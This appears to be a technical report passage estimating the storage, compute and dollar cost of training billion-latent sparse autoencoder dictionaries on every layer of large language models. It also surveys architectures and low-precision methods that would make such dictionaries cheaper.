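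Collecting the activations was mostly a software problem. Programs that run large models quickly split texts into chunks, combine chunks from different texts into one batch, and spread the work over several GPUs. Goodfire had to modify such a program to copy out the residual stream and track which vector belonged to which token. To avoid delaying the model, the modified program first copies the vectors to spare GPU memory, then moves them to main memory, then compresses them and writes them to disk.

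With this setup, an eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second. Ten such machines could finish in six hours, while a simpler approach would take nearly a week on the same hardware.

Gemma Scope 2 involved about 110 PB of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters, according to Google DeepMind's December 2025 announcement. At 16 bytes each, a trillion parameters take 16 TB of memory, so the project needed far more disk space than memory. A single billion-latent dictionary for Llama would have about 35 times as many parameters as all of Gemma Scope 2.

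Llama's residual stream takes 32,768 bytes per token at each layer in 16-bit numbers, or 4.1 MB for all 126 layers. For the token budgets considered so far, this comes to:

| Tokens | One layer | All 126 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 billion (OpenAI's budget) | 1.3 PB | 165 PB |
| 597 billion (n^0.65) | 20 PB | 2.5 EB |
| 2.6 trillion (proportional to n) | 84 PB | 10.6 EB |

The storage system that Meta built for pretraining Llama had 240 PB spread over 7,500 servers. It could hold the activations for all 126 layers at OpenAI's token budget, which would take 1.5 times as much space as the activations for Gemma Scope 2. At 597 billion tokens, the activations for one layer would take up 8% of the system's capacity, and those for all 126 would fill ten such systems. Even storing one layer in ten would slightly exceed the capacity of one system.

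Reading speed would be much less of a problem than it was for Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than 1 GiB per second to supply a single dictionary on Gemma 2 9B, so they built shared servers that let several training jobs at the same site use the same reads. Small dictionaries need data quickly because they process tokens quickly. A billion-latent dictionary needs so much arithmetic per token that 7,000 GPUs would process only about 80,000 tokens per second, which is 2.6 GB per second. Meta's system could supply hundreds of such dictionaries.

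### Compression and reuse

Activations can be stored at precisions other than 16 bits per number. SAELens, a widely used library for training dictionaries, stores 32-bit numbers by default, while several projects have used fewer bits. Draye and colleagues stored 8-bit numbers and applied ordinary file compression on top. They report that this reduced storage by a factor of up to 3.6, with a 12.5% error in the stored activations. They also report a larger reduction for the Llama 3.2 1B run, from about 20 TB to around 4 TB.

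Whether such errors harm the dictionary is hard to measure, because dictionaries come out differently for trivial reasons. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, trained a dictionary on uncompressed 32-bit activations and then retrained it on altered versions, keeping the order of the tokens the same. He counted a latent as recovered if some latent in the retrained dictionary had nearly the same pattern of activation, with a correlation above 0.9. The results for one layer of GPT-2 small were:

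| Change | Latents recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Smallest possible change to one number in a million | 70.5% |
| Rounding to 16 bits | 60.6% |
| Rounding to 4 bits after standardizing | 38.0% |
| Different random seed, same activations | 23.0% |
| Simple rounding to 4 bits | 15.6% |

Only 60.6% of latents are recovered after 16-bit rounding, but nearly 30% are lost even when almost nothing is changed. Yeung therefore compares the effect of each format with that of changing the random seed, which researchers routinely accept. By that standard, 4-bit storage is acceptable if the program first standardizes each of the d coordinates, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Simple rounding fails because a few coordinates are much larger than the others and stretch the scale, so most of the other numbers are rounded to only a few different values.

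For Llama, standardized 4-bit storage would cut the space for one layer from 20 PB to 5 PB, and the space for all layers from 2.5 EB to about 615 PB. The all-layer total would still be two and a half times the capacity of Meta's system.

The test is weak evidence about a billion-latent dictionary, though. Yeung counted only latents that activate on more than 0.1% of tokens, because correlations for rarer ones were unstable. A billion-latent dictionary is meant to capture one-in-a-billion concepts, which are a million times rarer than that. The advantage also shrank when training used ten times as many tokens. A closely related 4-bit format then recovered only 1.09 times as many latents as a change of seed did, down from 1.63 times. That run covered 328 million tokens, counting repeats, which is less than a thousandth of 597 billion.

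Reusing activations saves less space as dictionaries grow. Koriagin and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16,000 latents on 153 GiB of activations from Llama 3.1 8B instead of 9.54 TiB. They read the smaller set 64 times and lost almost no quality. Their widest dictionary, with 128,000 latents, allowed only an eightfold saving. Their trend implies that a dictionary with 2³⁰ latents would need 1.3 to 2.6 trillion distinct tokens, which would take up 43 to 86 PB per layer. A run of 597 billion tokens with no repeats would take up only 20 PB, so a lab can't count on reuse to save space at this scale.

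### Storing or recomputing

A lab without enough disk space to store activations can generate them during training by running the subject model again. *Online* training, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it, streams text through the subject model, keeps the activations in a small buffer, uses them once and discards them. Zhuo and colleagues trained on all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B this way. Their buffer held activations for 163,840 tokens, about 97 GB in 16-bit numbers. Storing the activations for all 3.2 billion training tokens would have taken 1.9 PB.

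One forward pass over T tokens uses T/(3D) of the pretraining compute, or 1.3% for 597 billion tokens. That pass produces the activations for every layer, so a lab that held all 126 dictionaries in memory together would need only one pass. Training one dictionary at a time without storing activations would take 126 passes, or 160% of pretraining compute if each pass ran through the whole model. Stopping each pass at the layer whose dictionary is being trained would reduce this to about 80%, since the average layer is halfway through the model.

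Between these extremes, the four groups of about 32 dictionaries would need one pass each. The four passes would total 5% of pretraining compute, or about 3% if each pass stops at the last layer in its group.

Another option combines storage with recomputation. A transformer can compute the residual stream after layer 61 using only the residual stream after layer 60 for the tokens of the same text. A lab could therefore store one layer's activations, train that layer's dictionary, and run the stored activations through the next layer of Llama to get the next set. The whole project would use a single forward pass and 20 PB of disk, or 40 PB while it writes the new set. The lab would have to keep the activations for every token of each text. It couldn't store them in 4-bit numbers, because the rounding errors would build up from layer to layer, but 16-bit storage would introduce no error if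 Llama runs in the same 16-bit format.

| Method | Forward passes | Share of pretraining compute | Disk | GPUs to hold the dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 126 dictionaries at once | 1 | 1.3% | Buffer only | 890,000 |
| Four groups of about 32 | 4 | 3–5% | Buffer only | 225,000 |
| One at a time, recomputing | 126 | 80–160% | Buffer only | 7,000 |
| One at a time, everything stored | 1 | 1.3% | 2.5 EB | 7,000 |
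| One at a time, carried forward layer by layer | 1 | 1.3% | 20–40 PB | 7,000 |

Google stored all the activations for Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, and they expected this to hold in general. The advantage of storage should be even larger for Llama, because regenerating all the activations takes about 20 times as much arithmetic per stored byte as it did for Gemma 2 9B. This is partly because Llama is much larger and partly because the Llama projection uses 16-bit numbers and one site per layer instead of three.

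They also named three conditions that would favor recomputing: a hard limit on disk space, disks that are too slow, and knowing the exact training settings in advance. The first would probably apply to a billion-latent project, since very few organizations have 2.5 EB to spare, and the third would nearly apply as well. Storage suited Google because it used the same activations for many training runs. Draye and colleagues likewise found that storage is worthwhile once a project reuses its activations often enough. A lab training billion-latent dictionaries could hardly afford a second attempt at full width, so it would have less reason to store them.

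At this width, the choice makes little difference to the total bill. Koriagin and colleagues give a formula for how much compute a lab saves by storing activations and reusing them, where U is the number of distinct tokens:

compute ratio = T × (C_gen + C_dict) / (U × C_gen + T × C_dict)

C_gen is the compute for generating one token's activations, and C_dict is the compute for training the dictionary on them. For Llama, C_gen is 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP. With sparse kernels, C_dict is 5.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP at OpenAI's width and 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP at 2³⁰ latents. Even if generating activations took no compute (U = 0), the total would fall by a factor of about 2.5 for the narrower dictionary and only 1.02 for the wider one. The 126 separate passes would take 160% of pretraining compute, far less than the 70 times pretraining compute needed to train the dictionaries.

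In practice, recomputing activations would probably take more GPU time than these FLOP counts suggest. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters per token, so Goodfire's 14,000 tokens per second is roughly 110 trillion FLOP per second for each GPU. That is a little over a quarter of what Meta's GPUs achieved when pretraining Llama. The two companies may have used different GPUs, and mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently, but a lab should probably allow for several times the ideal GPU time.

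The way a lab mixes its tokens can further increase the compute it needs. Zhuo and colleagues kept at most 512 random tokens from each text so that each batch would draw on many different texts, but the model still had to process the tokens they discarded. If a lab did the same with texts of 8,192 tokens, it would have to run Llama on 16 times as much text, and a single pass would take 20% of pretraining compute instead of 1.3%. Keeping all the tokens and using a larger buffer would be better. For Gemma Scope, Google shuffled activations in groups of about a million, and a group that size would occupy only 33 GB for one layer of Llama.

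## Which pretraining cost to compare with

The ratio of 70 projected for Llama 3.1 405B compares the dictionaries only with the model's main pretraining run. A lab could also compare them with all the training the model received or with its whole research budget, or look at their price in dollars. Relative to a research budget like OpenAI's, the ratio for Llama's dictionaries would be about ten times lower. The ratio also depends on the subject model. For Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model, the ratio to pretraining is almost three times as high as for Llama, even though its dictionaries would take only about a fifth as much compute.

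### Training compute of the largest models

Few companies publish their training compute, so most figures are outside estimates. The research institute Epoch AI maintains the most useful list:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and training time |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
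| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements |

The GPT-4 estimate allows a guess at the compute used to train OpenAI's own dictionary. If GPT-4's residual stream is as wide as Llama's, training 16 million latents at one layer with sparse kernels took about 0.1% of GPT-4's training compute. If it is half as wide, the share was about 0.05%.

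Apart from the estimate for Claude Opus 4, which Epoch labels speculative, the estimates from benchmark scores are the least reliable in the table. Epoch fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the compute of the others. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, which is reasonably close, but more than four times the true figure for DeepSeek-V2. These errors carry over to R. If a model took half as much compute as Epoch estimates, its dictionaries take twice as much compute relative to pretraining.

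Data on newer models is less complete. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. The New York Times has since put GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, uses that figure to compare generations of OpenAI's models.

Anthropic seems to have used much less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this figure covers post-training as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Nesov had previously guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models and now thinks some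 of them took less than a third of that, which suggests that even a careful outsider's estimate can be too high by a factor of more than three.

### How the ratio changes as subject models grow

Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This growth lowers R for a dictionary of fixed width n and token budget T, because R is proportional to (n/d) × (T/D) and both d and D tend to grow with the model.

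Suppose a lab increases pretraining compute tenfold and splits the increase evenly, so that parameters and tokens both grow 3.2 times. If the number of layers grows in step with d, parameters grow as d³, and d grows by only about 1.5 times. The product of d and D then grows 4.6 times, so R falls by the same factor. In general, with C for pretraining compute:

R ∝ C^(−2/3) for fixed n and T

If pretraining compute grows fivefold a year, R falls by a factor of 2.9 each year. A dense model with Llama's proportions and 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining would have an R of about 8 for dictionaries with a billion latents per layer trained on 597 billion tokens, compared with Llama's 70. R would reach 1 at about 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of pretraining, some 22 times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. R falls because pretraining compute grows faster than dictionary compute. A larger model has more layers and wider vectors,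 so the same number of latents per layer takes about 2.2 times as much compute for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

All this assumes that a billion latents would work as well for the larger model as for the smaller one, and they probably wouldn't. In OpenAI's tests on models of the GPT-4 family, Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed more latents to reach the same error and that "the exponent is worse", meaning that each increase in width reduced the error by less. Small differences in the exponent matter. If, for example, error fell as n^(−0.10) for a small model and n^(−0.08) for a large one, where n is the number of latents, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as many latents for the small model and 5,800 times as many for the large one.

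The comparison is an imperfect guide to autoencoder width because Gao and colleagues used 32 active latents per token for every model. A larger model may use more features at once, and some of its extra error would then come from that limit rather than from having too few latents.

How much wider dictionaries could get without raising R depends on how many extra tokens they need. The middle column gives the growth in width that keeps R constant when pretraining compute grows tenfold. The last column gives the change in R if the number of latents per layer instead grows 3.2 times, in proportion to the model's parameters.

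| Token rule | Growth in width that keeps R constant | R if width grows 3.2 times |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 4.6 times | Falls by about a third |
| n^0.65 | 2.5 times | Rises 1.4 times |
| Proportional to n | 2.2 times | Rises 2.2 times |

The dictionary width needed for full coverage plausibly grows with the subject model's parameter count, since Adler and Shavit conclude that parameter count is a good estimate of how many features a network computes. This may overestimate the width needed for a single layer, because part of the model's growth comes from added layers. But if width does grow this way, and wide dictionaries need tokens in proportion to their width, the compute needed for full coverage grows faster than pretraining compute as the subject model is scaled up.

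Better training methods could also raise R. McCandlish attributes many recent capability gains to algorithms as well as more compute. If a lab finds a way to pretrain an equally capable model with a third of the tokens, and dictionary training doesn't improve, R triples.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them per token, so its pretraining was cheap for its size. It has 61 layers and a residual stream of 7,168 dimensions, and Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. For a billion latents per layer, with sparse kernels and the n^0.65 token rule, the calculation is:

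pretraining = 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion = 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

one dictionary = 2 × 1.07 billion × 7,168 × 597 billion = 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

all 61 layers = 61 × 9.2 × 10²⁴ = 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

R = 5.6 × 10²⁶ / 3.0 × 10²⁴ = about 190

Training a dictionary for one layer would take three times as much compute as pretraining for Kimi K2, and 55% as much for Llama. Under the proportional token rule, R for all layers would be about 810.

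Most of the difference from Llama comes from Kimi K2's residual stream, which is less than half as wide. This more than halves the compute for a dictionary but cuts the compute for a standard dense layer by a factor of about five. Kimi K2's layers also use slightly fewer parameters per token than a standard dense layer of the same width, which brings the factor to about six.

Nevertheless, covering Kimi K2 would take less compute, at 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its 61 dictionaries compared with 2.65 × 10²⁷ for Llama's 126. Kimi K2's R is higher only because Moonshot pretrained it with about a thirteenth of Llama's compute. For a lab with a fixed number of GPUs, the dictionaries' total compute should matter more than R.

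Counting all trillion parameters would lower R to about 6, but Moonshot never did that much computation. The full parameter count may still affect how wide the dictionaries need to be. If the number of features grows with everything a model has memorized, it depends on all the model's parameters, not just those used for a given token. Kimi K2 has about two and a half times as many parameters as Llama, so it could need more latents, which would make its R even higher.

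The result is less alarming with OpenAI's width and token budget of 16.8 million latents per layer and 40 billion tokens. Training dictionaries at all 61 layers of Kimi K2 would then take 20% of the model's pretraining compute, compared with 7% for Llama.

### Reinforcement learning and other later training

Pretraining is no longer the only expensive stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes the second stage as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The cost of a dictionary meant to explain the model people use, as Anthropic's dictionaries were, should arguably be compared with the combined cost of both stages, since the lab paid for both to get that model.

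If later training takes s times as much compute as pretraining, including it in the comparison divides R by 1 + s. If the two stages take equal compute, Llama's ratio falls from 70 to 35 and Kimi K2's from 190 to 95. Later training would have to take nine times as much compute as pretraining to bring Llama's ratio down to 7, so including it doesn't by itself make the project practical.

Later training accounts for a larger share of the money spent than of the FLOP. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating text, which uses GPUs inefficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining achieves 15–35% of a GPU's peak speed. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another. At the middle of these ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs roughly two to seven times as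 much as a FLOP of pretraining.

### A laboratory's research compute

Labs also run many experiments before the final run and train some models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, including post-training, made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. They found 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. If Llama's final run made up a similar share of the compute Meta used to develop it, R would fall from 70 to between 7 and 16.

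A fair comparison would include pretraining experiments in the denominator only if it included dictionary experiments in the numerator. Google, for example, trained each Gemma Scope dictionary at about five levels of sparsity. Denain and Wu measured dollars instead of FLOP, and they note that experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs. The final runs therefore probably accounted for more than 9.6% of the FLOP, which would make the drop in R smaller.

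For a company the size of OpenAI, it may be more useful to compare how long each job would occupy its GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If each ran at the 400 trillion FLOP per second that Meta achieved with Llama, pretraining Llama would take 15 hours. Training the full set of dictionaries would take 44 days, or 35 to 61 days across the interval. Under the proportional token rule, the dictionaries would take about six months. These times assume that OpenAI stops serving ChatGPT users, because the capacity estimate includes the GPUs that serve customers.

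### The price in dollars

Denain and Wu convert FLOP to dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a program achieves. For an H100 with 16-bit numbers, the peak is about 989 trillion FLOP per second, so Meta's utilization for Llama was about 40%. At that rate, and at the $1.50–$3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the main projects would cost:

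| Project | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Llama 3.1 405B | 26 million | $39–79 million |
| Llama, OpenAI's width and token budget, all layers | 1.9 million | $3–6 million |
| Llama, 2³⁰ latents, one layer, 597 billion tokens | 15 million | $22–44 million |
| Llama, 2³⁰ latents, all layers, 597 billion tokens | 1.8 billion | $2.8–5.5 billion |
| Llama, 2³⁰ latents, all layers, 2.6 trillion tokens | 7.9 billion | $12–24 billion |
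| Kimi K2, 2³⁰ latents, all layers, 597 billion tokens | 390 million | $0.6–1.2 billion |

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and a billion latents at every layer of Llama would have cost roughly that whole budget. Covering every layer at OpenAI's width would cost a few million dollars, which a frontier lab could easily afford. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the training cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

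According to that page, spending on the largest training runs is also growing 2.4 times a year. Training compute has grown about five times a year, which suggests that the price of a FLOP has roughly halved each year. The two trends cover somewhat different sets of models, but if the price keeps halving each year, a $4 billion project will cost about $1 billion two years later.

The table assumes that dictionary training uses GPUs as efficiently as Llama's training did. This is possible at least at small scale, since Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8% utilization with 131,072 latents. But they used dense training on eight chips, where nearly all the work was large matrix multiplication, which these chips do most efficiently. Sparse kernels remove most of that multiplication and leave less efficient work, such as fetching scattered decoder columns from memory. This is probably part of why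 Zhuo and colleagues' sparse decoding sped up training much less than the FLOP count implied.

Updating the parameters also takes time that a FLOP count leaves out. After each batch, Adam reads and rewrites every weight and its running averages, which moves about 28 bytes per parameter with the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. An H100 can move about 3.35 TB per second, so each update of a billion-latent dictionary on 7,000 GPUs takes about 0.04 seconds. With OpenAI's batches of 131,072 tokens, the encoder's arithmetic takes 1.6 seconds, so the update adds little. With Google's batches of 4,096 tokens, the arithmetic takes only 0.05 seconds, so moving data would take up nearly half the GPUs' time. Lieberum and colleagues recommend larger batches for wide dictionaries for much the same reason.

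If utilization were 20% instead of 40%, the full set for Llama would cost $5.5–11 billion for the same FLOP. Differences in number format can widen the gap with pretraining further. Some labs now pretrain in 8-bit arithmetic, for which Denain and Wu use a peak speed about 1.5 times that of 16-bit. Even at equal utilization, a lab that pretrained in 8 bits and trained its dictionaries in 16 would pay about 1.5 times as much per FLOP for the dictionaries as for pretraining.

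## Ways to make very large dictionaries cheaper

With sparse kernels, nearly all the compute for training dictionaries goes to one operation, in which the encoder scores every latent for every token:

compute ≈ sites × tokens × 2 × n × d

Training sparse autoencoders with a billion latents at each of Llama 3.1 405B's 126 layers would take between 70 and 300 times the model's pretraining compute, depending on how the token budget grows with width. Reducing this compute requires fewer sites, fewer tokens, or less work per token. Memory is a separate problem, because each latent takes up half a megabyte during training whether or not it is active.

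Templeton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers could make the autoencoders themselves cheaper, perhaps with a mixture of experts, or find ways to learn rare features from less data. Most work since then has gone into cheaper autoencoders.

### Switch sparse autoencoders

In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Mudide, Engels and colleagues applied the idea behind mixture-of-experts language models to dictionaries. They split a dictionary into N smaller ones, called experts, and added a router, which is a small matrix with one row per expert. Each activation vector x then goes through three steps:

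1. The router scores all N experts and converts the scores into probabilities.
2. The most probable expert, i, encodes the vector, keeps its k strongest latents and decodes them. The other experts do nothing.
3. The expert's output, multiplied by the router's probability for that expert, becomes the reconstruction:

x̂ = p_i(x) × E_i(x − b_pre) + b_pre

Multiplying by p_i makes the router trainable. The discrete choice of one expert gives no gradient, but p_i changes smoothly with the router's weights. An extra loss term trains the router to divide tokens evenly among the experts. The encoder's compute per token falls from 2dn to 2dn/N, plus 2dN for the router, which is negligible in a wide dictionary.

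Mudide and colleagues tested the design on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 820 million tokens. At fixed compute, each expert had 24,576 latents, as many as the whole TopK dictionary used for comparison. Eight experts together had 196,608 latents for roughly the same work per token, and they reconstructed the activations better at a wide range of sparsities. At fixed width, the researchers divided 24,576 latents among 16 to 128 experts. This reduced the work per token by a factor of up to 128, but the error was consistently higher than the TopK dictionary's.

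A Switch autoencoder could often match a TopK dictionary's error with about a tenth of the compute, but it needed more latents.

Some of the extra latents are duplicates. Each token reaches only one expert, so a concept that occurs alongside many different concepts needs a latent in several experts. Between 5% and 10% of the Switch latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent, while the TopK dictionary had almost no such near-duplicates. Looser overlap between latents also increased.

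A reader in an online discussion of the work pointed out that if one expert has the latent for "inside a parenthesis" and another has the latent for "attempting a coup", only one of them can activate on a token where both apply. Duplicating a latent across experts solves this for common concepts, but a rare concept may not appear often enough for several experts to learn it.

Another reader pointed out that the released code seemed to compute every expert's latents for every token and then discard all but the chosen expert's. If so, the experiments used far more FLOP than the published graphs showed. The reader thought the results would still hold for code that ran only the chosen expert, but wanted to see GPU time as well, since moving data might be the bottleneck. An author replied that wider TopK dictionaries took substantially longer to train, which suggested that the encoder was a major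 bottleneck. He was also working on a version that would put experts on different GPUs. A third reader wrote a simple loop over the experts and found it much faster than the full multiplication for large dictionaries.

### The best case for Llama

A billion-latent dictionary with 64 experts would have 16.8 million latents in each, the width of OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary. Every token would therefore need about as much work as in a dictionary of OpenAI's width, and the ratio to pretraining compute would fall accordingly:

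R = 70 / 64 = 1.1

With a token budget proportional to width, R would fall from 300 to 4.7. These are best cases because they ignore the loss of quality at fixed width. If the saving were only tenfold, as in the comparison at equal error, R would be between 7 and 30.

Each dictionary's parameters and optimizer state would still take up 563 TB. The pre-activations for a batch of 131,072 tokens would shrink from 281 TB to about 4.4 TB, because only the chosen expert computes them. The token budget wouldn't shrink and might have to grow. If a concept appears 600 times in 597 billion tokens and the router splits those appearances between two experts, each expert's latent for the concept gets about 300 examples instead of 600.

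Collecting activations would also become a large part of the total compute. Running Llama again for each of the 126 dictionaries would take 1.6 times the pretraining compute, which is more than training the dictionaries would take. Collection already takes more than training for small dictionaries. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), running Mistral-7B to get the activations took about 25 times as long as training on them, so reducing the encoder's compute would save almost no time.

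GPU time would fall less than the FLOP count. On 7,000 GPUs, the encoder's arithmetic for one batch would drop from 1.6 seconds to 0.025 seconds, but Adam's update would still take about 0.04 seconds because it reads and rewrites every parameter. Each step would therefore be about 25 times faster, even though the encoder's arithmetic would be 64 times faster. Data movement would probably be the main bottleneck for dictionaries this wide.

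### Other ways to route tokens

Activating several small experts per token can take the same compute as activating one large one. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) divided 24,576 latents among 64, 128 or 256 experts and activated two, four or eight of them, respectively, so the encoder always scored 768 latents per token, a thirty-second of the total. They then selected the strongest latents across all the active experts. They also added a learned scaling that exaggerates the differences between latents in the same expert.

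The method had 24% lower error and 99% less redundancy than earlier mixture-of-experts dictionaries. It should also let a token more easily activate two unrelated latents at once.

Xu and colleagues also found that the original Switch design failed to beat a TopK dictionary that used the same compute, which seems to contradict Mudide and colleagues. But Xu and colleagues gave each Switch expert only 768 latents, one per dimension of GPT-2 small's residual stream. The experts in a billion-latent dictionary for Llama would have about 1,000 latents per dimension, so Mudide and colleagues' result, with 32 per dimension, is probably the better guide.

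If the subject model is a mixture of experts, a lab may not need to train a router. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, reused the router of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which sends each token to eight of its 128 experts. They gave each expert its own dictionary of 512 latents, so they scored only 4,096 of the 65,536 latents for each token. After 10 million training tokens, these dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs. A control with the same number of parameters, which scored all 65,536 latents for each token, explained 48.1%.

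Bistras and Johnson's version took 10–16% more accelerator time to train than the control, even though it scored only a sixteenth as many latents. They suspect the extra time came from sending tokens to different dictionaries, running many small matrix multiplications, and using an optimizer that still updated everything. The method reuses the model's router, so it doesn't apply to Llama 3.1 405B, which has none. It could apply to Kimi K2, although the dictionaries would describe the outputs of individual experts instead of the residual stream.

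### Factorized and hierarchical encoders

An encoder can also save work by building many latents from a few shared parts. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the latents into groups called heads. Each head has two short lists of units, with a units in one and b in the other. Every pair of units, one from each list, makes a latent:

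latent strength = √(u × v) if u and v are both positive, otherwise 0

Here u and v are the strengths of the two units. The head has a × b latents, but its encoder needs only a + b rows. With four units in each list, eight rows produce 16 latents, which halves the encoder's work.

The formula works like a logical "and". One unit in a trained dictionary responded to the suffix "-like", to compass directions and to spiritual topics. Pairing it with a unit for regional descriptions gave a latent for geographical directions, while pairing it with one for spiritual concepts gave a latent for spirituality and consciousness.

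Kurochkin and colleagues cut the encoder's FLOP by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of the explained variance. A 40% cut would lower R for Llama from 70 to 42. Memory would fall by only about 20%, because the decoder still has a full column for every latent. Larger savings are possible in principle, but the lists in their main experiments had at most eight units on the shorter side, which limits the saving to less than a factor of eight. Their widest dictionary had 65,536 latents.

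Concepts also form hierarchies, which an encoder can use to skip most of its computation. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), Muchane, Richardson and colleagues gave each latent in an ordinary TopK dictionary its own small dictionary of more specific latents. A latent for dogs, for example, might have sublatents for corgis and greyhounds. The encoder evaluates sublatents only when their parent is active, and at most one per parent can be active.

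Muchane and colleagues trained hierarchical dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B. One with 64 sublatents per parent matched the reconstruction of a standard dictionary that took four times as much compute. Training was also slightly faster in practice than training a standard dictionary of the same top-level width, because a penalty on overlapping latents replaced the usual extra loss for dead latents.

This design could also save memory. Each group of sublatents works in an eight-dimensional subspace, so a sublatent needs 16 parameters, plus a share of the two matrices that convert between the subspace and the residual stream. For Llama, a parent with 64 sublatents would need about 18 × d parameters, compared with 128 × d for 64 ordinary latents. A dictionary with 16.8 million parents and about a billion sublatents would therefore take 79 TB, or about 1,000 GPUs, instead of 563 TB. In the best case,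 R would fall to 1.1, as with 64 Switch experts.

However, if the saving at equal error is only fourfold, R would be about 17. The hierarchy also has to suit the concept. A rare pathogen can get a sublatent only if some parent activates on text about it and has a subspace that distinguishes it from its siblings. Nobody knows how often this would be true of the kinds of concepts that justify a billion latents.

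Sparse decoder columns also save memory. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, each column has few nonzero entries, such as 7 or 50 out of 512. With 4,096 latents, these dictionaries preserved more of the subject model's performance than dense dictionaries with fewer latents but the same number of parameters. The encoder still has to score every latent, so R changes little.

Finding a token's strongest latents is also the same problem as finding the best matches in a vector database, which can be done quickly with an approximate index. In principle, an encoder could use such an index to skip nearly all the latents. None of these papers tries this. One difficulty is that training changes the latents at every step, so the index would keep going out of date.

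The widest encoder that these papers describe in detail is a hierarchical one with about 280,000 latents in total, roughly a four-thousandth of 2³⁰.

### Low-precision training

Storing numbers with fewer bits reduces memory without changing the design of the dictionary. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire, who works at Goodfire, compared eleven combinations of precision on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B. For a dictionary with 262,144 latents on one H100, the results were:

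| Setting | Peak memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in 32 bits | 49.57 GiB | 0.179 seconds |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit optimizer state | 22.46 GiB | 0.127 seconds |

The first attempt saved no memory because of a bug. A few small quantities had stayed in 32 bits for safety, and whenever one of them was combined with the largest array in the calculation, the software converted the whole array to 32 bits. Fixing this nearly halved peak memory.

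A second way to save memory is to recompute intermediate values in blocks of 65,536 latents instead of storing them. This halved memory use again but made each step 1.3 to 1.4 times slower. With both methods, a dictionary with 1,048,576 latents fitted on a single GPU alongside Gemma 2 2B. That run lasted only 200 steps, so it doesn't show whether a dictionary of that size would be good.

Storing weights and gradients in 16 bits and the optimizer's two running averages in 8 bits would take 6 bytes per parameter instead of 16. A billion-latent dictionary for Llama would then need 211 TB of memory, or about 2,600 GPUs instead of 7,000. Arithmetic in 16 bits is also faster, but the projected dollar cost already includes that speedup. Multiplying in 8 bits should be faster still, but at a million latents it made each step about 5% slower.

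On 113 classification tasks, dictionaries with 8-bit optimizer state did as well as full-precision ones, within the noise. But their error was 23 times that of full-precision dictionaries on the first token of each sequence, where Gemma's activations are about 14 times larger than usual. Training had excluded these tokens.

Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that preserve the average, reduced the error to about twice that of full precision. It used no extra memory and added less than 2% to the time per step. With 4-bit optimizer state, the classification scores fell too.

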